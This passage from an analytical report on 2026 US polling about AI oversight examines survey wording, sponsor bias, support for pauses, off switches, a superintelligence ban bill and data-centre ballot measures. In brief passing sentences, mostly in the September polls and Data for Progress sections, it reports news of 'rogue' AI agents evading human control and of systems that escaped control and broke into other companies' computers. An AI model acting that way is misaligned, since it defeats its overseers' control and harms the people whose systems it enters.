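| Focus on safety review instead of AI opportunity | 69 | 19 | 55 | Yes |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, instead of light-touch oversight | 68 | 20 | 53 | Yes |
| Required instead of voluntary review | 65 | 22 | 50 | No |
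| Formal safety review before release | 65 | 19 | 44 | Yes |
| Government-led instead of company-led standards | 62 | 24 | 49 | Yes |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59 | 23 | 51 | Yes |

These are different policies, so the range does not isolate the effect of wording. A voter could, without contradiction, support a testing law and oppose letting the government write the standards. Six of the eight questions included an argument against oversight, and more than half of voters supported oversight each time. Those results are stronger evidence than the three statements about control, but they suggest more modest support, since none of the six exceeded 71%.

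The highest figure, 78%, came from the question with the least attractive alternative, no regulation at all. Few people wanted that, so the figure is the share who preferred some rules to none. Among voters aged 18 to 34, support was 75% on that question but between 44% and 55% on the other seven. Supporters in this age group outnumbered opponents on every question, but these voters were more divided about particular forms of oversight than their answers on the off switch suggest.

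National security testing had the least support overall, and it was more popular with Republicans (65%) than with Democrats (56%). Some Democrats may have objected more to the Trump administration doing the testing than to the testing itself. If so, support for oversight depends partly on who is in office, and the same could be true of support for an off switch if a government controlled it.

### The sponsor and its methods

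The AI Policy Institute has a clear interest in these results. It describes its purpose as educating policymakers and the public about its view that AI urgently needs public oversight because superintelligence poses catastrophic risks. Its founder and executive director, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, which the institute calls "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". Manifund's fundraising page *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education* defines success for the institute as a large increase in awareness of highly capable AI in Congress and among the public.

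That interest shows in how the report describes its methods. It says that the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the questions comparing guardrails, a ban and no regulation only described each option. Only three of the survey's 12 forced choices on policy stated a case for each side. The institute may mean that a rival option counts as an objection, but "no regulation" is a weak one. The report also calls its framing balanced, even though the statement about Congress presented a serious risk of losing control as a fact.

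In its defence, the institute published its full wording and results, so anyone can make these criticisms. Its 2023 comparison with YouGov is a weaker defence, because the report doesn't list the questions or give either set of figures, and the comparison was three years old by the June survey.

Two earlier polls by the institute produced similar results. In January and February 2026, it surveyed likely voters in ten competitive House districts and in eight states. In both polls, 81% chose guardrails, while 8% and 6% chose no regulation. These results make it unlikely that the June result was a fluke, but all three polls had the same sponsor and would share any bias in how it recruits respondents or describes the options.

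Evidence from a sponsor with different views is more useful. ITIF, the think tank that criticised the Blue Rose poll, commissioned Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), in which 79% of US adults said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. This shows that polls by groups other than AI-risk campaigners also find large majorities for human control, though it doesn't confirm the off-switch figure because weapons are a special case.

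People's tendency to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement probably raised the 86% somewhat, but it is unlikely to have created the majority. When the Sentience Institute reversed a question about slowing AI in 2023, the two sets of answers overlapped by eight points, while support for the off switch would have to fall by more than 36 points to drop below half. It is much less certain that this support would survive a stated drawback, such as slower AI development or the sudden loss of a service people rely on, because the institute did not mention one.

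## Three national polls in September 2026

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for the kind of oversight that its polls measure. Three organisations that do not campaign on AI policy ran national polls in September 2026, and their results are a useful check on the institute's. CBS News published its poll on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University published one on 30 September. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel between 24 and 28 September.

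AI was prominent in the news that month. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September. They included Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, rarely agree in public. Within days the industry had split over whether to coordinate a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), which also described growing worry about AI evading human control. Much of that worry was about "rogue" AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own and stop doing what people want.

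People's general view of AI shows little sign that the news made them more cautious than usual. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse, compared with 55% and 34% when the university asked the same question in March.

### Human control as a government priority

AP-NORC asked how important several aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Smaller majorities gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

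Respondents rated each aim separately, so nobody had to choose between them. At least three in ten must have rated both human control and innovation highly. The order of the aims is more informative than the size of any one figure. Competition with China scored more than 30 points lower than human control, which suggests that people were not simply approving of everything.

People may have been thinking of everyday concerns when they rated human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*.

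Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to human control, innovation and protecting workers, but they were much further apart on the speed of development. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% of all adults.

Although eight in ten supported the aim, neither party was widely trusted to achieve it. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party.

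### Slowing and stopping

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents which of four positions on what US AI companies should do came closest to their own. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining positions or gave no answer. The "stop" option is a conditional pause, since development could resume after an evaluation.

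CBS News similarly reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they were optimistic about scientific advances.

The agreement between these two polls makes their results somewhat more credible, because the organisations usually find respondents in different ways and a bias in one method would not necessarily appear in the other. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone randomly generated numbers. CBS News usually works with YouGov, which has an opt-in panel, and their AI survey in May interviewed 2,064 adults online.

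A yes/no question about a pause cannot separate people who want to stop from people who want to slow down. Someone who thinks companies should release a new model every two years instead of every few months may find that a pause goes further than she wants. She will probably still say yes, because that is closer to her view than "no", which would group her with people who are happy with the current speed. With four options, she can choose the slower pace, and only people who prefer stopping need to choose that option.

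Many people seem to be in her position. In the autumn of 2025, 64% told the Future of Life Institute's pollster that they supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. A year later, only 30% chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, even though its condition was easier to meet, since a company can have a system evaluated long before anyone can prove it safe. Both results could be accurate if about seven in ten of the people who preferred slowing down would also support a pause, which would account for the other 34 points. This estimate makes the rough assumptions that opinion did not change between the polls, that everyone who chose stopping would support a pause, and that nobody among the remaining 23% would.

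Support for a pause could exceed 30%, which is only the share who put stopping first. Some of the 47% might accept a pause if Congress proposed one and nothing milder was available. Moderate options also tend to attract people who have not thought much about a subject. "Slowing down" can mean anything from an extra month of testing to a strict limit on new models, so the people who chose it might not agree on a law.

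### Standards that slow companies down

Quinnipiac also found 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Unlike the off-switch question in June, this one included a downside. But 77% of the same respondents wanted development to slow down or stop, so a slower pace was hardly a downside for them.

Even if everyone who wanted to slow down or stop also supported the standards, another nine points of support must have come from the other 23%. At least 39% of that group therefore backed the standards, despite not having chosen a slower pace when it was offered. These supporters presumably accepted delay for the sake of safety.

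International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that, in the same poll, 81% said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% said the opposite. Staying at the forefront is a fairly abstract benefit, so people might give it more weight if a question linked it to jobs or national defence.

### Misuse and autonomous AI

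In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm, even though that month's news was largely about AI agents escaping control. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

Respondents were choosing the greater of two worries, so the 52% may well have been worried about agents too. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is a low bar, because people can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think is remote. Far fewer people agreed with a prediction of catastrophe in a YouGov poll for The Economist between 29 May and 1 June. The claim, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth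 will die. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

An off switch helps against loss of control, when a system does something its operators don't want, but it does much less against misuse, because operators who are causing harm have no reason to use it. People who mainly fear misuse may therefore want rules on who can have powerful AI, or an outside authority that can shut a system down against its owner's wishes. Many of these people are among the large majorities who support human control, but human control alone would not reassure them.

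### How many people say AI is moving too fast

Similar shares of respondents in four 2026 polls said AI was advancing too fast, though one result was somewhat higher. Pew Research Center found 63% saying "too quickly" in February. YouGov reported 71% on 9–11 May and 65% on a similar question about three weeks later, and AP-NORC found 64% saying "too fast" in September.

A slight change in wording, along with some chance variation, is a more likely explanation for the gap between the 71% and the 64% than a fall in concern over the summer. The gap is probably too large for chance alone, since even with a margin of error of ±4 points on the YouGov figure, a difference of more than about five points from AP-NORC's would be unusual. But most of the drop had already happened within YouGov's own polling by 1 June, when the wording changed, and it is hard to think of an event in those three weeks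 that would have reassured one American in 17. The 71% is best treated as the high end of a stable range.

The stability is a little surprising, because more than one in ten people gave no opinion on speed in YouGov's second poll and in Pew's, while almost everyone gave one in AP-NORC's. If undecided people had leaned the same way as everyone else, AP-NORC's figure for "too fast" should have been roughly ten points higher than the other two. People without a firm opinion may be fairly relaxed about AI, in which case leaving them out would overstate the public's concern.

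Who is worried may also have changed, even though the total stayed stable. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points. Republicans may have moved closer to President Trump, who opposes slowing down, while Democrats moved away from him. AP-NORC still found the parties close together on human control, so any split seems to be about speed in particular.

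Part of the gap could come from comparing an opt-in panel with a probability panel. A single pollster would need to repeat the same question to show that the parties have moved apart.

### Younger and older people

In a passage about the speed of development, Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over. In June, however, the AI Policy Institute found that the youngest voters were the least concerned age group, although concern outweighed excitement even among them.

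The two surveys used different questions, and the direction of the age gap depends partly on the subject. The table compares percentages from three pollsters' 2026 surveys, including Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults.

| Survey | Answer | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78 (born 1997–2008) | 82 (born 1946–1964) |
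| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | AI will reduce the number of jobs | 81 (born 1997–2008) | 66 (born 1946–1964) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Oppose the military using AI to select targets | 69 (born 1997–2008) | 32 (born 1928–1945) |
| YouGov, May–June | AI will have a negative effect on my life | 32 (under 45) | 38 (45 and over) |
| YouGov, May–June | AI will have mostly negative effects on the economy | 36 (under 45) | 45 (45 and over) |
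| AI Policy Institute, June | There should be a guaranteed off switch | 74 (18–34) | 94 (65 and over) |

Age made little difference on Quinnipiac's general question about concern. Younger people were much more worried about jobs and more strongly opposed to military uses, while older people were more likely to want an off switch. A poll's choice of questions can therefore make either group look more worried.

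Pollsters have also disagreed on the same subject, so the choice of questions doesn't explain all the differences between polls. In May, CBS News (2026) and YouGov found that most people of all ages expected AI to reduce jobs, but younger people were less likely to expect this. Quinnipiac had found the opposite age difference two months earlier.

The polls may differ on how worry varies with age because the pollsters found their respondents in different ways. Young people were about as worried as older people, or more worried, in the random samples from AP-NORC and Quinnipiac, but usually less worried in the opt-in samples from the AI Policy Institute and YouGov. This may be because online panels attract young people who are at ease with technology.

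Careless answers could also explain some of the gap over the off switch. If young and old voters felt the same about it, about a third of the young respondents would have to choose at random between agreeing, disagreeing and "not sure" to bring their agreement down from 94% to 74%. A share that high can't be ruled out, since bogus respondents in opt-in panels often claim to be under 30, but a smaller one would explain only part of the gap.

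In the one exception to this pattern, a Fox News poll of registered voters found that people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. Fox News normally draws its voters at random from a voter file, so an opt-in panel cannot be the reason. However, Fox News asked about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked about its development. Young people use AI more than older people, and people comfortable using a chatbot may still dislike how quickly companies are building stronger systems. Young adults who register to vote may also differ from those who don't.

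Young people's opinions may also have been changing. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, found that Americans had become more negative about AI after two years of improving attitudes. The change was especially strong among young adults, who had grown more sceptical about AI's overall impact and its effect on jobs. This could help explain why older polls found young people more relaxed, but it is a weaker explanation for the conflict between the June and September results, because opinion would have had to change rapidly over one summer.

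The evidence for a general age gap in either direction is therefore weak. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, most people in every age group said AI was advancing too quickly, and adults under 45 were only somewhat more likely than older adults to call the pace about right (28% versus 18%). Age differences on particular subjects seem more reliable, especially young people's strong opposition to military uses.

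### Rivalry with China

The main political argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. If most Americans found this argument persuasive, support for a slowdown might not survive a serious campaign against it.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June. In the survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

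If 77% of people consider the US lead at least somewhat important and 64% think AI is developing too fast, at least 41% must hold both views, assuming opinion on the lead did not change much between June and September. These people might want the US to stay ahead while developing AI more slowly, or they might not have thought about whether the two aims conflict.

Differences between the parties fit the idea that rivalry weakens support for slowing AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, considered the lead extremely or very important. Republicans were also less likely to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But they may also answer both questions differently because they trust business more or follow a president who calls AI a race. Neither survey can show that concern about China makes them less worried about speed.

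Differences by age only partly fit the argument about rivalry. Among adults under 30, 26% considered the US lead in AI extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. The older group was also less worried in AP-NORC's poll, which fits the argument. But older voters were the most supportive of an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and they were less likely to say the pace was about right in YouGov's. Many older Americans apparently want the country to lead in AI and also want firm control over it.

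Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI than the US, 12% thought the US was more advanced, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. A warning that a slowdown would cost the US its lead may not mean much to people who think China is already ahead, but they might be even more reluctant to slow down for fear of falling further behind.

In Public First's 2024 poll, only 35% chose responsible development when the question said it might let China take the lead. Pew's figures suggest that support for slowing could fall about that low only in an extreme case. If the 43% who care most about the lead were all among the 77% who chose slowing or stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, and all of them changed sides after hearing about China, support would fall to 34%. The loss would almost certainly be smaller, since some of the 43% must already oppose slowing down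 and others would keep their view. A majority could still support slowing if fewer than about six in ten of the 43% changed their minds.

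## The poll on the Sanders–Casar bill and the 2026 election

In early September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm and think tank, asked likely US voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and 68% supported it. The bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

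### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. According to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. People who violated either part could face up to 20 years in prison.

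The bill's full text followed on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems that took at least 10^25 calculations to train. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

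This pause has no fixed length. The president nominates the head of a cabinet department and the Senate confirms the choice, so a president who disliked the new department could leave it short of staff, which would prolong the pause under the bill.

The definition of superintelligence matters even more, because that part of the bill is permanent. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. Many people would call a system that only matches humans artificial general intelligence (AGI), a step below superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,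 said the model might qualify as AGI. If it does, the summary's definition could cover a product already on the market. Stan describes a narrower definition in the bill's text, which covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. Both definitions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

### What has happened to it

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach". Casar told reporters that other critics, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause in the US without an international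 agreement.

Prominent Democrats were also cautious. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely presidential candidates were avoiding the subject, which the progressive pollster Adam Carlson called "a big strategic error".

In a Senate speech on 1 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and was still asking colleagues to pass the bill, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses by then, but President Trump could veto it.

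### The Data for Progress poll

Data for Progress published its results on 9 September, six days after the bill was announced and two weeks before its text was released. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the firm surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters. Of these, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, leaving about 7% with no opinion. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

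Common Dreams paraphrases the question instead of quoting it. It reports that respondents gave their view of a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. The article does not mention whether they heard the names of the bill's sponsors, its prison terms or arguments against it, any of which could have changed the result.

The party figures suggest that the question did not emphasize the bill's sponsors. Sanders is one of the best-known politicians on the American left, and many Republicans would probably have opposed a bill they knew was his, making the gap between the parties wider than nine points. The gap probably reflects a real difference, since chance alone would rarely produce one of more than six to eight points if each party made up about a third of the sample.

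It is harder to tell whether respondents heard the case against the bill. Opposition was nine points higher than in Verasight's 2025 poll on a pause, which gave no opposing view, and fewer people were unsure. Hearing counterarguments could explain the higher opposition, but so could the permanent ban, which Verasight did not ask about.

In a 2024 survey, Data for Progress questioned 1,225 likely voters from a web panel and reported a margin of error of ±3 points. If the 2026 poll used the same method, its margin would be about ±2.7 points by the simple formula, or about ±3.7 with a design effect like the AI Policy Institute's. Either margin is too small for sampling error alone to explain the majority.

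The bill may have polled better because several AI companies had recently admitted that their systems had escaped human control and broken into other companies' computers. The poll came out before the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed a slowdown on 12 September, so their support cannot explain the result.

### One question about two measures

Survey researchers call a question that covers two proposals but allows only one answer "double-barrelled". Someone who wants a pause but not a permanent ban cannot answer it accurately. She might say yes because the bill contains something she wants, or no because the bill goes too far.

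The table shows three imaginary electorates, in percentages. In each, everyone who wants at least one of the measures says yes, so the poll result is always 68%.

| | Electorate A | Electorate B | Electorate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want both measures | 68 | 30 | 20 |
| Want only the pause | 0 | 38 | 24 |
| Want only the ban | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Want neither | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| **Total support for the pause** | 68 | 68 | 44 |
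| **Total support for the ban** | 68 | 30 | 44 |

In electorate C, neither measure has majority support, yet the bill gets 68%. If people who want only one measure say no to the bill, the result will instead understate support for each.

Electorate C is unlikely, because majorities in other polls supported a pause when asked about it alone. Verasight found that 67% supported a pause until regulations were stronger, a condition much like the bill's. Support for a permanent ban seems to be lower. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, only 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% preferred to wait for proof of safety, though some of them might accept a permanent ban if Congress offered one.

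The real electorate is therefore probably somewhere between A and B, with solid support for the pause and less for the ban. Data for Progress could have checked this by asking about each measure separately, or by asking some randomly chosen respondents about only one.

The combined question is defensible. Members of Congress vote on whole bills, so a pollster who wants to know whether the public would support this one has to describe all of it. The 68% is a fair measure of support for the package as respondents understood it, but citing it as support for a permanent ban is misleading.

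The poll also doesn't show that voters prefer the package to milder rules. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, likely voters chose mandatory safety measures over a temporary ban by 66% to 21%. Some supporters of the bill may have liked it because it would also eventually lead to rules.

### The Bryson Gillette survey

In late September, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligence without mentioning a pause. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it if someone built it.

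The 58% who said they opposed companies building superintelligence help to set an upper limit on support for the bill's ban, because anyone who wants to outlaw superintelligence permanently should also oppose companies building it. If the two samples are comparable, at least ten of the 68 percentage points of support for the bill came from people who did not say they opposed this. Some of them presumably wanted only the pause.

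Support for the ban could also be well below 58%. Some people might object to private companies building superintelligence but accept a government project, or object only until researchers can control it. Others may dislike the idea but not want to send anyone to prison for it.

The 61% measures an expectation, and people who share it can want different policies. Someone who thinks humans would lose control might still oppose a US ban because she believes China would build the system anyway. Another person might expect humans to stay in control but oppose superintelligence because of its effect on jobs. At least 19% of voters must have both expected humans to lose control and opposed superintelligence. The overlap is probably much larger, since expecting to lose control is an obvious reason to oppose superintelligence.

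Bryson Gillette is a public affairs and communications firm, so companies worried about their reputation are likely clients. It therefore has some interest in finding that people distrust AI companies, although it is not campaigning for the bill.

### How much AI weighs in voting

A voter can support a bill and still ignore it when choosing a candidate. AI can change her vote only if she thinks the candidates differ on it and she cares about it more than the other issues on which they differ.

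AI has become more important to voters since September 2023, when fewer than 1% named it as the country's top political issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. But AI could still rank well below the cost of living. A TechYes article about the midterms said that the economy and immigration remained priorities for many voters, and quoted an analyst who did not yet see AI becoming a major national issue.

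The Blue Rose ranking also covers AI in general, and Gizmodo's report is mainly about economic worries. A voter who ranks AI highly as an issue because she fears for her job may have no opinion on superintelligence. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people from web panels, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic. Many of those who think AI is moving too fast may not feel strongly enough to vote on it.

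Some pollsters ask whether a candidate's position would change people's votes. In a poll that the advocacy group Demand Progress publicised in December 2025, respondents were asked about a Democrat in Congress who backed a bill against state AI regulation. According to Common Dreams, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said this would make them less likely to support that politician, while about one in seven in each group said it would make them more likely to. Such answers usually overstate the effect on elections, because saying "less likely" is an easy way to express disapproval of a policy. A loyal Democrat who gives that answer will probably still vote for the Democrat if the alternative is a Republican.

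Candidates often differed little on data centres. TechYes cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, in which 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. In Michigan, the Republican Senate nominee, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and a Democratic House nominee, William Lawrence, wanted to pause both data centres and AI models. When both candidates in a race oppose data centres, a voter cannot use her vote to express a view on them, even if she cares about no other issue.

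Two analyses published after the 3 November election are consistent with this. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI was newly prominent and that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. None of these issues is about superintelligence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

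Transformer also noted that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and those funded by the AI industry did poorly. That could influence Congress, because politicians notice which groups back winners. It is weaker evidence about voters' views, because campaign groups choose which races to enter, and in a year when Democrats won by wide margins, a group's record depends heavily on how many Democrats it supported.

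### The data-centre ballot measures

The best evidence of what people actually did comes from local votes on data centres, which house the computers for AI and other online services. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures in ten states that would restrict construction, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Giella counts 47 measures, 46 of which passed.

Unlike polls, these votes had real consequences, including the possible loss of jobs and tax revenue, and both sides had time to make their case. Opposition to data centres evidently persists through a campaign, but nobody knows whether the 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill would.

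The measures covered only places where one had reached the ballot, which is most likely to happen where a project has already angered people. But opposition extends beyond those places. Fox News and Gallup polls each found that 70% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their area.

However, the votes are weak evidence of public opinion on an AI pause, because people can oppose a local data centre and still want AI to improve. Opponents campaigned mainly on electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and surveys suggest that people voted against data centres for the same reasons. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* cites a poll in which 18% named water use as a major concern, 18% energy consumption and 14% broader environmental effects. Only 14% said their main concern was a negative view of AI itself.

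A local restriction also does much less than a pause, because the company can build in another county and AI development continues. Enough restrictions would eventually slow development, since training the largest models requires a lot of computing power. Sanders has backed a separate bill for a national moratorium on building AI data centres. Some voters may have wanted to slow AI development, but a vote against one data centre does not show how many did.

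## Who should make the final decision and who should supervise AI companies

The Sanders–Casar bill would have a new federal department supervise AI companies. Human oversight can also apply to individual decisions, such as whom to hire or how to read a medical scan. Pollsters usually ask about the two separately, and people give clearer answers about decisions.

### Decisions about people

In July 2026, the National AI Opinion Monitor, led by Rutgers University researchers, asked 5,154 US adults about AI's role in decisions that can change someone's life. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. For hiring, 34% would accept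 AI that assists but doesn't make the final decision, compared with 26% for parole.

A rule that a human must always make the final decision would therefore satisfy only some of the people who object to unsupervised AI. It would suit those who accept AI as an assistant, but for each decision, about half of the sample wanted no AI involvement. On parole, more than one in ten respondents gave none of these answers, presumably because they were unsure or preferred some other arrangement.

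Respondents who accepted AI assistance may also have disagreed about what counts as "assisting". An employer might use AI to summarise every application for a manager, or to reject 900 of 1,000 applicants before a manager looks at the rest. A human chooses the new employee in both cases, but in the second, AI makes the final decision about the 900 it rejects.

People can't ask a human to review an AI's decision if they don't know AI was involved. Among respondents, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76% said the same about companies making decisions about customers, and 77% said so about schools evaluating students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these.

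The sample came from opt-in sources through the research company PureSpectrum, which set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Given the usual weaknesses of opt-in samples, real support for unsupervised decisions is probably even lower than the survey found.

### Using AI without trusting it

In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% used chatbots in February, so the figure depends on what counts as use, and perhaps on the sample.

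Growing use of AI is weak evidence that people are ready to hand decisions over to it. In the Rutgers survey, nearly a third of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI, and 48% of daily users were worried about it, compared with half of all adults. Daily users were also no better informed. Although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, they judged only 49% of 12 factual statements correctly, against 48% for the whole sample. If people drop their objections as AI spreads, familiarity is a more likely reason than understanding.

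The share of people with confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, the same as in late 2024, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the two surveys, so people may have been judging the government and companies behind AI as much as the technology.

On each of the five matters, at least 36% of adults must have had this general confidence and still refused to let AI decide alone. One reason may be that people trust AI less when a question mentions moral judgement. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64% trusted it not much or not at all. For unbiased decisions, the figures were 32% and 56%.

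Doubts about bias can't be the whole explanation, though. About a third of YouGov's respondents trusted AI to be unbiased, more than three times the share who would let it choose employees or grant parole unsupervised. Some people apparently think AI would be fair but still want a human in charge, perhaps so that someone can hear an appeal or take the blame for a mistake.

A CBS News poll of 2,500 adults in March 2026 covered more ordinary tasks. People were comfortable leaving AI to proofread or search online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis (CBS News, *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, 2026). Age made only a slight difference. People who rejected AI for their own finances or taxi rides were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it to analyse intelligence,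 which suggests that some of them have a general attitude to delegating to AI rather than judging each task separately.

The CBS question was about having AI do the task, so it doesn't show how people feel about supervised AI. Someone who is uncomfortable with a diagnosis from AI may be glad for her doctor to use it as a second opinion. For a taxi passenger, the only similar compromise is a human driver who stays in the car.

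### Monitoring the most capable systems

Most US adults also want someone to oversee the most powerful AI systems, whatever they are used for. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through RAND's American Life Panel. Respondents rated how important it was that AI systems that rival or exceed human capability "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation. On a scale up to 10, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10.

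The word "responsible" makes this question easy to agree with. A respondent who thinks every existing regulator is incompetent can still want a responsible one, so the 78% measures support for oversight by a trustworthy body.

Sargent and colleagues then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. More respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among people who chose a form of governance, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support.

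Managing and operating a system is a different job from supervising the company that runs it. A passenger can trust an airline to fly the plane and a government agency to inspect it. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they expected the question to be easier to answer than an abstract one about governance. But some respondents who picked private firms may also have wanted a strict outside inspector.

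Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, but some respondents may also have chosen it because they distrusted everyone on the list. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that someone who rated monitoring at 10 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" as an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5, and about 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". People who care most about oversight were therefore fairly willing to name an overseer, which fits the idea that many of the others had no firm opinion.

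Support for a multinational partnership may be fragile. International scientific organisations also came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, but neither poll mentioned that the US might have to give up some control. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a spring 2026 survey, asked respondents to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence and full US control. Coordination led by only 49% to 41%, although 83% had supported slowing such systems until people understand the risks better.

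### Choosing a regulator

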